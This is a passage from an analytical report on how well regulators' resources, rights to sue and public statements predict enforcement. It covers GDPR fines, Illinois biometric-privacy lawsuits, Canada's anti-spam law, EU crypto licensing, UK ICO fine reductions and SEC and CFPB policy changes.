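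The authorities in Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia had few technical experts and said they lacked resources, but they still planned to look for breaches widely, and some also planned to be strict. Sivan-Sevilla found that they did not carry out these plans and investigated and fined relatively little. The authorities in France and Poland, which had more experts and said they had enough money, came closer to doing what they planned.

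This is reasonable evidence that a shortage of resources can stop a regulator from doing what it intends, but it has several weaknesses:

- Slovakia does not fit the group. The study's own comparison of enforcement records puts it among the three authorities that both investigated and fined the most.
- The authorities themselves judged whether they had enough resources, and a regulator has an interest in saying that it needs more.
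- The number of employees per complaint had a correlation of only 0.17 with the share of complaints investigated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Staffing relative to workload was therefore almost no help in predicting how often an authority investigated.
- No feature was necessary for any result, so the study does not show that strict enforcement requires ample resources.

Bulgaria showed the opposite pattern to the underfunded group. Its authority reported too few resources and a fairly soft approach, but 77% of its enforcement decisions were fines, the highest share in the study. That may be because part of its budget depends on the fines it collects, although this is only one case. The SEC's fees give it no such incentive. It collected $2.06 billion in fees in 2001, but its budget was $430 million. A forecaster should therefore check where a regulator's money comes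 from as well as how much it has.

### The Dutch budget rose, but fines did not

The Dutch authority is also the best-known counterexample. Its budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, according to noyb. In 2023 it had almost €37 million to spend and imposed €1.98 million in fines. noyb concludes that authorities' unwillingness to act against large companies is a bigger problem than their lack of resources.

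Fines are not meant to pay for a regulator, so the gap between its fines and its budget is a poor measure of how well it works. The flat number of fines is better evidence, though noyb's figures end in 2023 and large cases take years. The Dutch authority's 2026 fine against Uber was about 22 times the authority's 2023 budget. But it imposed only four fines in 2025, so if the extra money does lead to more fines, it has been slow to do so.

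A regulator can grow without bringing more cases if complaints take up the new staff's time. Suppose each investigator works 1,600 hours a year, each complaint takes two hours to handle, and a full investigation takes one person half a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 20 | 32 |
| Complaints a year | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Investigators needed for complaints | 12.5 | 25 |
| Investigators left for full investigations | 7.5 | 7 |
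| Full investigations a year | 15 | 14 |

This authority has 60% more staff but completes one fewer investigation. A flood of complaints probably doesn't explain the Dutch record, though, because the Dutch authority's count of complaints more than halved between 2019 and 2022. A flood is unlikely even if the authority changed how it counted complaints. A preference for advice or warnings, or a few very large investigations, would fit the record better.

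The example also shows why money can be necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. Even if twenty investigators spent no time on complaints, they could complete at most 40 full investigations a year, whatever the law allowed. How many they complete also depends on how much of their time the regulator chooses to spend on cases.

The size of a regulator's backlog can indicate whether it has reached that maximum. SEC officials often explained a fall in enforcement actions by saying they were too busy, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021). If a regulator has a long queue of open cases, new staff should lead to more decisions. If it has no queue and still brings few cases, more money alone will probably change little.

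Reverse causation matters less to a forecaster than to a government deciding what to fund. If a legislature gives a regulator more money because it wants strict enforcement, the increase is a useful sign even if the money makes little difference. The increase is misleading when the legislature is reacting to a scandal, because the regulator would have brought many of the cases that follow without it.

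### Do technical experts make a difference?

Brave, which markets its web browser on privacy, published an early count of the technical specialists working on investigations at data protection authorities in *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020). Brave found 305 specialists across the EU and the United Kingdom, and half of the national authorities had five or fewer. The British authority had 22 specialists and the French one had 28, although the British budget was three times as large.

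These figures are more than six years old, so they can be compared with later enforcement. The table lists them with the share of cases that ended in a fine from 2018 to 2023, for the five countries with the highest shares and the six with the lowest in noyb's ranking.

| Country | Technical specialists, 2020 | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 1 | 6.84% |
| Bulgaria | 7 | 4.19% |
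| Cyprus | 2 | 3.12% |
| Greece | 12 | 2.65% |
| Croatia | 5 | 2.54% |
| Ireland | 21 | 0.26% |
| Sweden | 4 | 0.25% |
| Finland | 3 | 0.21% |
| Poland | 2 | 0.18% |
| France | 28 | 0.10% |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.03% |

The number of specialists does not distinguish the countries that fined most often, where the median is five, from those that fined least often, where it is four. Slovakia had only one specialist but the highest share of fines, probably because its fines are small and an authority needs little technical knowledge to fine a company for ignoring a request.

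The pattern is different for the total amount of fines. Ireland and France, which had the most technical specialists in the table, also imposed the most in fines in 2025. Specialists may help an authority build large cases against technology companies. But Ireland also has those companies' headquarters, and France is the largest country in the table, so specialists may explain only a small part of the difference.

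The number of specialists also depends on how they are defined. Sivan-Sevilla gives Poland as an example of a large authority with dozens of technical experts, while Brave counted two. Brave included only people who worked on investigations or enforcement, which may account for much of the gap. A forecaster using the higher number would expect far more enforcement from the Polish authority than one using the lower number.

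### Which staffing figure to look for

None of these studies tests different staffing figures against each other, so the choice depends on what the forecast is about.

The best predictor of the number of cases is probably the number of investigators working on the law divided by the number of companies it covers. This ratio comes closest to measuring the chance that the regulator will examine a given company. It is useful when one agency oversees many employers, as under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Total staff is a poor substitute because many regulators have other duties. The British authority had 680 employees in 2020, but only 3% of them worked on technology.

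When the number of investigators per company is not available, cases per investigator is a rough alternative. Brave also counted the cross-border cases each authority led. Luxembourg led 87 with six technical specialists, or about 15 per specialist, compared with about six in Ireland and one in Spain. Luxembourg has since imposed very little in fines apart from the overturned one against Amazon. That is consistent with a shortage of staff, though it is only one small country.

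How a regulator assigns its staff can matter more than how many it has. Cases about companies' financial reports fell from about 18% of the SEC's enforcement actions in the first half of the fiscal year to about 10% in the third quarter. In August 2026, while its enforcement division was working with reduced resources, the SEC set up a unit for accounting and financial reporting fraud. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, cites the new unit as a reason not to read the fall as a retreat from these cases.

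Technical staff matter more when a regulator must understand a complex product before it can prove a breach, as the EU AI Office must when it supervises general-purpose AI models.

For very large fines, the number of lawyers who can defend a decision in court may matter most. Laws such as the DMA cover only a few companies, so the number of investigators per company can seem high, but those companies can afford long appeals. Brave reported that authorities hesitated to act against large technology firms, even in clear cases, because they could not afford the legal costs. Brave was campaigning on the issue, and Ireland has since imposed very large fines, but the Irish authority can collect most of that money only if its lawyers win in court.

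## Does it matter who may bring a case?

Rules on who may bring a case can change the number of cases more than a hundredfold. They are a much poorer guide to when the cases will start, because that also depends on courts, lawyers and the spread of the technology that a law covers. Three features of the text matter most:

- Whether the people affected can sue for themselves.
- Whether complainants, including campaign groups, can make a regulator act.
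- Which regulator receives the case when a company operates in several countries.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and report problems. Patrols are direct but expensive. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are more efficient, so a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily given up on oversight.

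Regulators can likewise patrol for violations by companies or rely on complaints as alarms. Complaints work only if someone can notice the violation and someone else responds. People know when they receive spam or when an employer asks for a fingerprint, but job applicants usually can't tell that software has rejected them unfairly. This is a weakness of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, because the city relies on complaints to enforce it.

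Regulators can also ignore complaints, but a private right of action lets the person who notices the breach go straight to court.

### Illinois: quiet for years, then hundreds of lawsuits

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act was the first American state law on biometric data, and the first to let the people affected sue. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Companies must tell people what they collect, why and for how long, and must get written consent. Anyone "aggrieved" by a breach can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or their actual losses if those are higher. They can also recover their lawyers' fees.

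Hardly anyone would go to court alone over $1,000, but the fixed sums add up in a class action, where one lawsuit covers everyone in the same position. If an employer scans the fingerprints of 2,000 workers without consent, the claim is worth at least $2 million, and a law firm that keeps a third of it earns about $670,000.

Illinois passed the law in 2008, but Duane Morris (2024), a law firm that defends companies against class actions, counted only about two lawsuits a year from 2008 to 2016. The table covers later years. Its 2017 figure comes from the firm's data in Legal Newsline, and its figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the firm's *DMCAR Trend #4*. The 2019 figure comes from ILR, the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns against such lawsuits.

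| Year | Lawsuits | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | About 2 a year | |
| 2017 | 57 | |
| 2019 | Nearly 300 | January: people can sue without proving harm |
| 2022 | 362 | |
| 2023 | 417 | February: every scan counts as a separate breach |
| 2024 | 427 | August: the legislature limits damages to one award per person |
| 2025 | 150 | |

#### The rulings that encouraged lawsuits

The 2019 ruling depended on the meaning of the word "aggrieved". A 14-year-old boy had scanned his fingerprints for a season pass at a Six Flags amusement park, and his mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued. Six Flags argued that nobody had suffered any harm. The Illinois Supreme Court decided that a breach of the boy's rights under the law was enough to make him "aggrieved". By June 2019 lawyers had filed 151 class actions, about one a day.

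The ruling can't be the whole explanation, because filings had already begun to climb in 2017. The technology was also spreading, and there were probably far fewer fingerprint time clocks to sue over in 2008. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 909 federal cases from 2015 to 2024 and found that they largely followed the use of biometric technology. Fingerprints featured in 52% of the cases and faces in 40%, and lawsuits over exam-monitoring software increased during the pandemic. *Who Benefits from BIPA*, a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88% of lawsuits were disputes between workers and employers over biometric timekeeping.

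Federal cases alone rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. These counts are lower than the totals in the table because plaintiffs usually file in state courts, and many cases reach a federal court only when the defendant moves them there.

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for plaintiffs on two more questions. It gave people five years to sue, and it held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a company breaks the law every time it scans a finger without consent, not only the first time. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. The judges noted that courts could award less and suggested that the legislature review the question. Lawyers filed 122 lawsuits in the two months after the ruling, up from 74 in the two months before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric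 Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023).

#### What companies paid

Settlements have been far smaller than $17 billion. The first class-wide settlement, in 2016, was for $1.5 million. The largest under the law was Facebook's, which agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million over face recognition in users' photos. White Castle settled for $9.4 million, which was less than 0.1% of its estimate and about $1,000 per employee before lawyers' fees.

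Chamber of Progress examined eight consumer settlements and found that, on average, individuals received $506 and each plaintiffs' law firm received $11.5 million per case. The group represents companies that face such lawsuits, and its sample is small. But the figures fit the economics of class actions, in which lawyers' fees are the main reason to file.

#### The legislature steps in

In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one award per company for the same method of collecting data. White Castle's maximum liability to its 9,500 employees would have been between $9.5 million and $47.5 million under this rule.

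Filings still rose slightly that year, then fell by 65% in 2025. The amendment probably explains much of the fall, but not all of it. Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also pointed to other factors, and Duane Morris suggests that other privacy laws had become more profitable for plaintiffs' lawyers. This explanation is compatible with the amendment having an effect, since lower damages in Illinois make other laws relatively more attractive.

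On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the limit on damages also applies to lawsuits already under way when it took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. That reduces the value of many older claims in federal courts, but Illinois state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law.

A forecaster who looked only at this law's first five years would have predicted almost no enforcement. The text gave better reason to expect many lawsuits, because it combined a right to sue with fixed damages and lawyers' fees, but nothing in it indicated that the lawsuits would take a decade to arrive.

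Texas has a similar law that only the state's attorney general can enforce. It has led to very few cases, but in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice the largest settlement in Illinois. A private right of action is therefore a good sign that a law will lead to many cases, but not that it will lead to the largest payments.

### Canada suspended its right to sue

Canada's anti-spam law took effect in 2014 and bans companies from sending commercial messages without the recipient's consent. It also included a private right of action, due to start on 1 July 2017, which would have let people claim C$200 per breach, up to C$1 million a day, according to Smart & Biggar's *Anti-spam legislation's private right of action suspended*. A company would have reached the daily limit by sending 5,000 emails without consent.

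The government suspended the right in June 2017, less than a month before the start date. The explanatory note in Canada Gazette's *Order in Council Repealing the Coming into Force of the Private Right* (2017) lists the Retail Council of Canada and the Canadian Marketing Association among those who wrote to object. They argued that the law was too unclear for companies to face lawsuits under it and that Parliament should review it first. Supporters of the original date replied that Parliament had already chosen it. The three agencies that enforce the law took no position. The Canadian Bar Association supported the delay and argued that Canadians would still have "robust and comprehensive" public enforcement.

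The penalties since then do not support that description. The main enforcer, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), can fine a business up to C$10 million per violation. *Canada’s anti-spam legislation Performance Measurement Report 2024-2025* (Government of Canada, 2025) puts the CRTC's total penalties between 2014 and early 2025 at just over C$3.6 million, about a third of the maximum for a single violation. In the last of those years, the CRTC received 414,630 complaints and imposed about C$137,000 in penalties, or 33 cents per complaint.

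From October 2025 to March 2026 it received another 189,908 complaints. The CRTC's *Enforcing Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2026) lists 11 warning or information letters and 96 demands for documents in that period, but no penalties.

There are fewer possible cases than complaints. About 98% of complaints are emails that people send to a reporting address, and many concern scams, whose senders are hard to trace. Even so, 11 letters in six months is a small response.

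Companies have also won reductions in their penalties. CRTC officials told a parliamentary committee that they had imposed about C$2.5 million in penalties in the law's first three years, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. But the CRTC's *Enforcement Highlights* (2021) lists only about C$805,000 in penalties payable by September 2021, plus C$668,000 from negotiated settlements. Part of the gap comes from the case of Compu.Finder, a training company. The CRTC fined it C$1.1 million, then cut the penalty to C$200,000 for 317 emails after the company contested the case (Gratton 2017, *CASL Enforcement Decision*).

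Nobody can know how many lawsuits the suspended right would have produced. The fixed damages resembled those in Illinois, and Canadian courts allow class actions, so lawsuits against large retailers seem likely to have followed, though they might have taken years to begin, as in Illinois.

At the end of 2024 the right was still not in force. Canadian law would repeal it a year later unless the government brought it into force or either house of Parliament voted to keep it, according to Department of Justice Canada's *2025 Annual Report Statutes Repeal Act* (2025). A forecaster should therefore check whether a right to sue has taken effect, and give it less weight if its start date is still in the future and business groups oppose it.

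### How complainants can push a privacy regulator

The GDPR also lets people sue companies, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they must show they suffered damage. This requirement is nearly the opposite of the Illinois rule and makes mass lawsuits less attractive.

Complainants have more power over the regulator. A data protection authority must handle every complaint, and people can take it to court if it does not update them within three months or if they disagree with its decision. They can also ask a non-profit group to complain for them. But they cannot insist on a fine, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an authority may decide not to impose one even when it has found a breach.

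noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, estimates that €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 resulted from its litigation, or almost 40%. noyb has an interest in a high figure because it depends on supporters who want to see results.

noyb's share also depends almost entirely on two cases against Meta, which ended in fines of almost €1.6 billion. Without them, its share would be about €0.1 billion out of €2.7 billion, or less than 4%. Whether noyb caused the largest fine, of €1.2 billion, is debatable. Ireland opened the investigation behind it on its own initiative in 2020, although the investigation grew out of a 2013 complaint by Schrems and two later court rulings.

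noyb's estimate does show that a persistent complainant can have a large effect on the total amount of fines through a few cases.

### How the lead-authority rule works

Under the lead-authority rule, also called the one-stop shop, a case goes through these steps:

1. Someone complains to the authority in their own country, or an authority notices a problem itself.
2. If the case crosses borders, the authorities establish where the company has its main base in the EU. The authority there becomes the lead authority.
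3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
4. The other authorities have four weeks to object.
5. The lead authority can accept an objection and change the draft. If it refuses, the EDPB settles the dispute by majority vote, and the lead authority must follow the result.
6. The lead authority issues the final decision. Any fine goes to its own country.

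The other authorities have little influence until the lead authority produces a draft decision, so one slow regulator can delay enforcement across Europe. In urgent cases another authority can impose measures in its own country for up to three months, as Norway did against Meta in 2023.

A company's main base is where it makes its decisions about data, which is not always its official headquarters. France's authority was able to fine Google €50 million in January 2019, after complaints from noyb and another group, because Google's Irish office did not yet make those decisions. Companies can therefore influence who regulates them by moving those decisions to an office in another country.

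### Ireland as both bottleneck and largest fining authority

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, called Ireland "the bottleneck of enforcement" in *5 years* (May 2023). By its count, Ireland had made eight final decisions after cross-border investigations, compared with 60 in Germany and 54 in France. The Irish authority used "amicable resolution", a settlement without a full investigation, to close 83% of the cross-border complaints it received.

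ICCL also reported that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in these cases. Only one other country had ever been in that position, and only once. The 75% needs some care:

- It represents six decisions out of eight.
- ICCL counted a decision as overruled whenever the EDPB had to settle a dispute about it, even though the EDPB sometimes rejected part of the objections.
- Ireland handles the largest companies, and their cases are the most likely to attract objections.

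The disputes nevertheless greatly changed some fines. Ireland first proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but fined it €225 million after the EDPB intervened in 2021.

When ICCL published its criticism, Ireland had already imposed about €1.3 billion in fines, more than any other country. It was making few decisions, but they concerned very large companies.

noyb argues that not much would be left of the Irish total without its two Meta cases. Its own averages don't support this. They imply that Ireland imposed about €2.86 billion from 2018 to 2023, so about €1.26 billion would remain. That is still more than Luxembourg's €746 million, the second-largest total at the time, though the EDPB had also pushed up some of the other Irish fines.

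By January 2026 Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. Ireland also imposed the largest fine of 2025, €530 million against TikTok for sending European users' data to China. No other authority objected to the draft decision in that case, or in the 2024 case in which Ireland fined LinkedIn €310 million. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that other authorities would keep having to overrule Ireland would have been wrong about both cases. The Irish authority may have learned from the earlier disputes what the others would accept.

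From April 2027, new EU rules will set deadlines for cross-border investigations, normally 15 months. If authorities meet them, the lead authority's speed should matter less.

### Crypto companies can choose their regulator

The choice of regulator matters even more under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which covers businesses such as crypto exchanges and companies that store crypto-assets for customers. A company needs a licence from only one national authority to operate in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area, as CryptoSlate's *European watchdog warns of ‘inadequate’ Malta crypto licensing for MiCA regulations* explains.

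A new company can choose the country where it sets up and applies for a licence, and other countries have no vote on the decision. This gives national authorities an incentive to be lenient, because the country that grants the licence gains jobs and fees, while most of the customers who would lose money if the company failed may live elsewhere.

Even the start date varied by country. MiCA's rules for these companies applied from 30 December 2024, but countries could let existing companies continue without a licence until the middle of 2026. Each country had complete discretion to shorten this period or not offer it, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2025). A company in one country could therefore still operate under old national rules when its competitors elsewhere already needed a licence.

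In April 2025 ESMA decided to review how Malta had licensed one crypto company, which it did not name. It was a patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's original sense, because ESMA was inspecting a regulator and not a company. According to BusinessNow.mt, ESMA gave Malta's authority these grades:

| Area | Grade |
|---|---|
| Supervisory set-up and resources | Fully meets expectations |
| Supervision and use of powers | Largely meets expectations |
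| Licensing | Partially meets expectations |

Malta had granted the licence while several "material issues" remained unresolved. Its lowest grade in the review was for the licensing decision, which matters most to other countries, and its highest was for resources, so a forecaster who looked only at staffing would have expected stricter licensing. The Maltese regulator, MFSA (2025), welcomed the review as confirmation that it largely met expectations.

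ESMA's evidence covers one licence in one country, so it doesn't establish that Malta is more lenient than other countries. But ESMA evidently thought the problems could arise elsewhere. It advised all national authorities to pay particular attention to parts of the licensing process, including whether a company's business model is sustainable and how the company is run (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta*, 2025).

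ESMA could only make recommendations, because it has no power to withdraw a Maltese licence. In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed transferring supervision of crypto companies to ESMA, which would make a company's choice of country much less important.

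## Can regulators be taken at their word?

Regulators' statements predict fairly well how often they will act over the next year or two, and against whom, but they predict the size of fines poorly. The statements can also lose most of their predictive value when a new leader takes over.

A statement is better evidence when the regulator would pay a price for breaking it. The list runs from the cheapest kind to the most costly:

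- **Speeches and interviews.** Officials who later act differently risk only some criticism.
- **Published priorities.** Legislators and campaigners can hold a regulator to its yearly plan, but courts usually can't.
- **Formal enforcement policies.** A British public authority must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, so a company can use the policy against it.
- **Notices of intended fines.** The regulator names a company and often an amount, and has to justify any change.
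- **Opened cases.** The regulator has already spent staff time and can withdraw only by a visible decision.

### The British regulator's "last resort"

The UK's data protection authority is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In August 2017, nine months before the GDPR took effect, its head, Elizabeth Denham, told companies that fines would remain "a last resort". She pointed out in a blog post, *GDPR*, that the ICO had issued fines in only 16 of the 17,300 cases it closed the year before, or 0.09%. The government's factsheet on the new law made the same promise (UK government, 2018).

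In joint guidelines of October 2017, other European regulators told authorities not to treat fines as a last resort. The law firm Kingsley Napley contrasted these guidelines with Denham's post. Denham's statement was informative because it departed from the regulators' shared position.

The ICO issued fines about as rarely as it said it would. *Divergence, Convergence and Challenges* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that 0.1% of the data breaches notified to the ICO in 2020/21 led to a fine. That is very close to the share Denham gave, though breach reports are not the same as the cases she counted. The ICO had imposed six GDPR fines by late 2021. Over the same period it imposed 63 penalties under a separate law on nuisance marketing, so fines were a "last resort" under the GDPR but not under every law it enforced.

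Total British fines under the GDPR are also low. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts them at £65 million from 2018 to January 2026. That is an underestimate, because the fines against British Airways, Marriott and TikTok, together with those issued in 2025, come to about £72 million. But £72 million is still only about 1% of the European total.

A forecaster who relied on the phrase "last resort" would have made the same prediction for 2019 and 2020 as for 2023, but enforcement differed greatly between the two periods. The ICO investigated more than 99% of 605 ransomware incidents in 2019 and 2020, but only 87 of 1,253 (7%) in 2023, according to Decision Marketing's *MPs urged to investigate ICO 'collapse in enforcement'*. The figures appear in its account of an open letter from campaigners, academics and lawyers, who chose them to support their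 call for Parliament to investigate the ICO.

### British Airways and Marriott

In the same post, Denham also dismissed predictions of massive fines made by scaling up the ICO's earlier penalties. Less than two years later, in July 2019, the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.39 million and Marriott £99.2 million for failing to protect customers' data from hackers. The proposed British Airways fine was 367 times the £500,000 maximum under the previous law.

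A notice of intention to fine is provisional. In both *Intention to fine British Airways £183.39m under GDPR for data breach* (2019) and *Intention to fine Marriott International, Inc more than £99 million under GDPR* (2019), the ICO said that the company and other European authorities could comment before the final decision.

In October 2020 the ICO imposed far smaller fines. The table takes the British Airways calculation from the ICO's decision (ICO, 2020) and the Marriott figures from ITPro's *Marriott International fined £18.4m for 2014 data breach*.

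| Stage | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Intended fine, July 2019 | £183.39 million | £99.2 million |
| New starting figure | £30 million | £28 million |
| After 20% off for mitigating factors | £24 million | £22.4 million |
| After a reduction for Covid-19: final fine | £20 million | £18.4 million |
| Total reduction | 89% | 81% |

The pandemic hit both companies hard but accounts for little of the reductions, taking £4 million off each fine. Lower starting figures account for £153 million (94%) of the £163 million reduction for British Airways and 88% of the reduction for Marriott.

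The more likely cause of the reduction is that the ICO changed how it calculated the fine. It had based the intended £183 million fine on an unpublished draft procedure that used bands of company turnover. British Airways objected, and the ICO had stopped using the procedure by the time it sent the airline a draft decision in December 2019, before the pandemic. The intended fine was 37% of the legal maximum, while the final fine was about 4% of it, or 0.16% of the airline's turnover.

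British Airways also argued that the ICO had to follow its published enforcement policy, and that a proper reading of it would lead to no fine or a much lower one. The ICO answered that the policy gave examples, not criteria, and that its £1 million figure only marked the point at which the ICO might convene an advisory panel. The policy was therefore consistent with no fine, £20 million or £183 million. The ICO's unpublished procedure was specific, but the ICO abandoned it. A formal policy is harder for a regulator to abandon, but it helps a forecaster only if it is also specific.

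### How much intended fines shrink

British Airways and Marriott are extreme cases, but large reductions are common. The table lists seven GDPR fines whose intended amounts the ICO made public before its final decision.

| Organisation | Intended fine | Final fine | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.39 million | £20 million | 89% |
| Marriott | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | 81% |
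| Clearview AI | £17 million | £7.55 million | 56% |
| TikTok | £27 million | £12.7 million | 53% |
| 23andMe | £4.59 million | £2.31 million | 50% |
| Advanced Computer Software | £6.09 million | £3.07 million | 50% |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | £750,000 | £750,000 | 0% |

The median reduction is 53%. The police service is the only public body in the table, and the ICO had already lowered the service's intended fine under a policy for such bodies. In two other cases, the ICO disclosed the intended fine only with the final decision. It cut the fine for the outsourcing company Capita by 69%, from £45 million to £14 million, after a settlement in which Capita admitted liability, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). It left the fine for the construction group Interserve unchanged at £4.4 million.

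When a British regulator gives a company notice of an intended fine, a forecaster should therefore expect the final fine to be about half the proposed amount. The sample is small and excludes any notices that ended without a fine, so the true average reduction may be larger.

Final fines can change on appeal. In 2021, a tribunal cut the ICO's £275,000 fine against Doorstep Dispensaree, a pharmacy supplier, to £92,000. More recent appeals have not succeeded. TikTok lost its case in August 2026 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). In December, Reddit withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million ICO fine over children's data.

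### Warnings about cases already under way

Regulators' statements are most reliable when they concern cases that are nearly finished. In 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, the ICO told the technology magazine Verdict that its first fines were coming soon and that action planned for the next few months would prove it was willing to act. The British Airways and Marriott notices followed that July.

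The same happened in 2026. On 5 February the ICO fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for misusing children's data. John Edwards, who had succeeded Denham, warned that companies ignoring the issue could expect similar action. The ICO fined Reddit 19 days later. It had sent Reddit its provisional findings the previous July (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*), so Edwards knew when he gave the warning that action against Reddit was coming.

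Such warnings give little indication of what will happen once the current cases are over. Edwards resigned in June 2026 after admitting to "inappropriate" humour (Stan, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*, 2026). On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work and existing powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

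### New leaders at the SEC

The ICO kept its position on fines after Denham left, but the SEC changed its policy on cryptocurrencies within weeks of new leaders taking office. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, maintained that the vast majority of crypto tokens were securities. On that view, companies that sold or traded them had to register with the SEC, as they would for shares. Under Gensler, the SEC sued many that had not registered, including the large exchanges Coinbase and Binance.

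The consultancy Cornerstone Research counts the SEC's crypto cases each year. The 2023 figure is calculated from the 30% fall Cornerstone reported for 2024.

| Period | New crypto cases |
|---|---|
| 2023, under Gensler | About 47 |
| 2024, under Gensler | 33 |
| January 2025, under Gensler | 5 |
| Rest of 2025, under new leadership | 8 |

Gensler's position did not soften between 2023 and 2024, but the SEC brought almost a third fewer cases in 2024. His speeches were a good guide to the kind of case the SEC would bring, but not to how many. Cornerstone Research's *Enforcement during Gensler administration was considerably higher than during the previous administration* (2025) notes that half of the 2024 cases came in September and October, just before the presidential election. The election may not explain the timing, because the SEC's financial year ends on 30 September and the agency usually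 files many cases that month.

Mark Uyeda, who became acting SEC chair in January 2025, announced that enforcement would focus on fraud and on protecting small investors, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Paul Atkins, who took over in April, promised a return to the SEC's "core mission" and a "sensible" approach to crypto, according to Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025). Neither would have been penalized for breaking his word, but their statements proved accurate. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* reports that all eight crypto cases the SEC opened under the new leadership alleged fraud.

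The cases the SEC had already opened were a much worse guide to later enforcement. The SEC dropped seven crypto lawsuits in 2025, including the one against Coinbase, although a judge had allowed most of that case to proceed in March 2024. The SEC said it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and was not judging the merits of the Coinbase case. Congress had not changed the securities laws behind these lawsuits. It passed a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, in July 2025, after the SEC had dropped the Coinbase and Binance cases.

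A dismissal can also bind an agency's later leaders. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (2026), the SEC dismissed some cases "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims again. A later chair who wanted strict enforcement would have to build new cases on later conduct.

SEC enforcement also declined outside crypto. The agency opened 313 cases of all kinds in the 2025 financial year, 27% fewer than the year before. According to NYU Stern, it brought 56 actions against public companies that year, 52 of them in less than four months under Gensler and the other four in more than eight months under the new leadership. The agency was also losing staff, so policy does not explain the whole decline.

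Penalty totals exaggerate the change. Chernin, Moran and Letson report in *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* that crypto penalties in 2025 came to $142 million, less than 3% of the 2024 total. But almost all of the 2024 total came from one settlement of about $4.5 billion with Terraform Labs, a crypto company that had collapsed in 2022.

### The same change at the consumer finance regulator

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of banks, lenders and payment companies, changed even more abruptly. Under Rohit Chopra, its director from 2021, it brought several large cases just before the change of government. In December 2024 it sued the operator of the payment network Zelle and three of the largest American banks for failing to protect customers from fraud. In January 2025 it sued the bank Capital One over interest on savings accounts.

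President Trump dismissed Chopra on 1 February 2025. The new leadership told staff to stop most work, and by early March it had dropped both lawsuits. In April an internal memo called for half as many inspections, a focus on fraud with identifiable victims, and less attention to digital payments. The CFPB had already changed course by then, so the memo described the new policy more than it predicted it.

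The CFPB even reduced a penalty it had already imposed. In January 2025 it ordered the money-transfer company Wise to pay about $2 million, and in May it cut that by 98%, to about $45,000.

The CFPB dropped these cases when its power to sue had not changed, and before Congress roughly halved the limit on its funding in July 2025. A case that an agency opens in the last weeks before a change of government is therefore weak evidence of what a company will eventually pay. But a state can still sue under its own law after a federal agency drops a case, as New York's attorney general did against Zelle's operator in August 2025.

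### Britain's warnings about crypto advertising

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had the same chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, before and after its new crypto rules, so its record shows how far a regulator follows through on its warnings when its leader doesn't change. From 8 October 2023, crypto companies anywhere in the world could advertise to British consumers only with approval and with clear risk warnings. For months beforehand, the FCA warned companies that illegal advertising was punishable by up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both.

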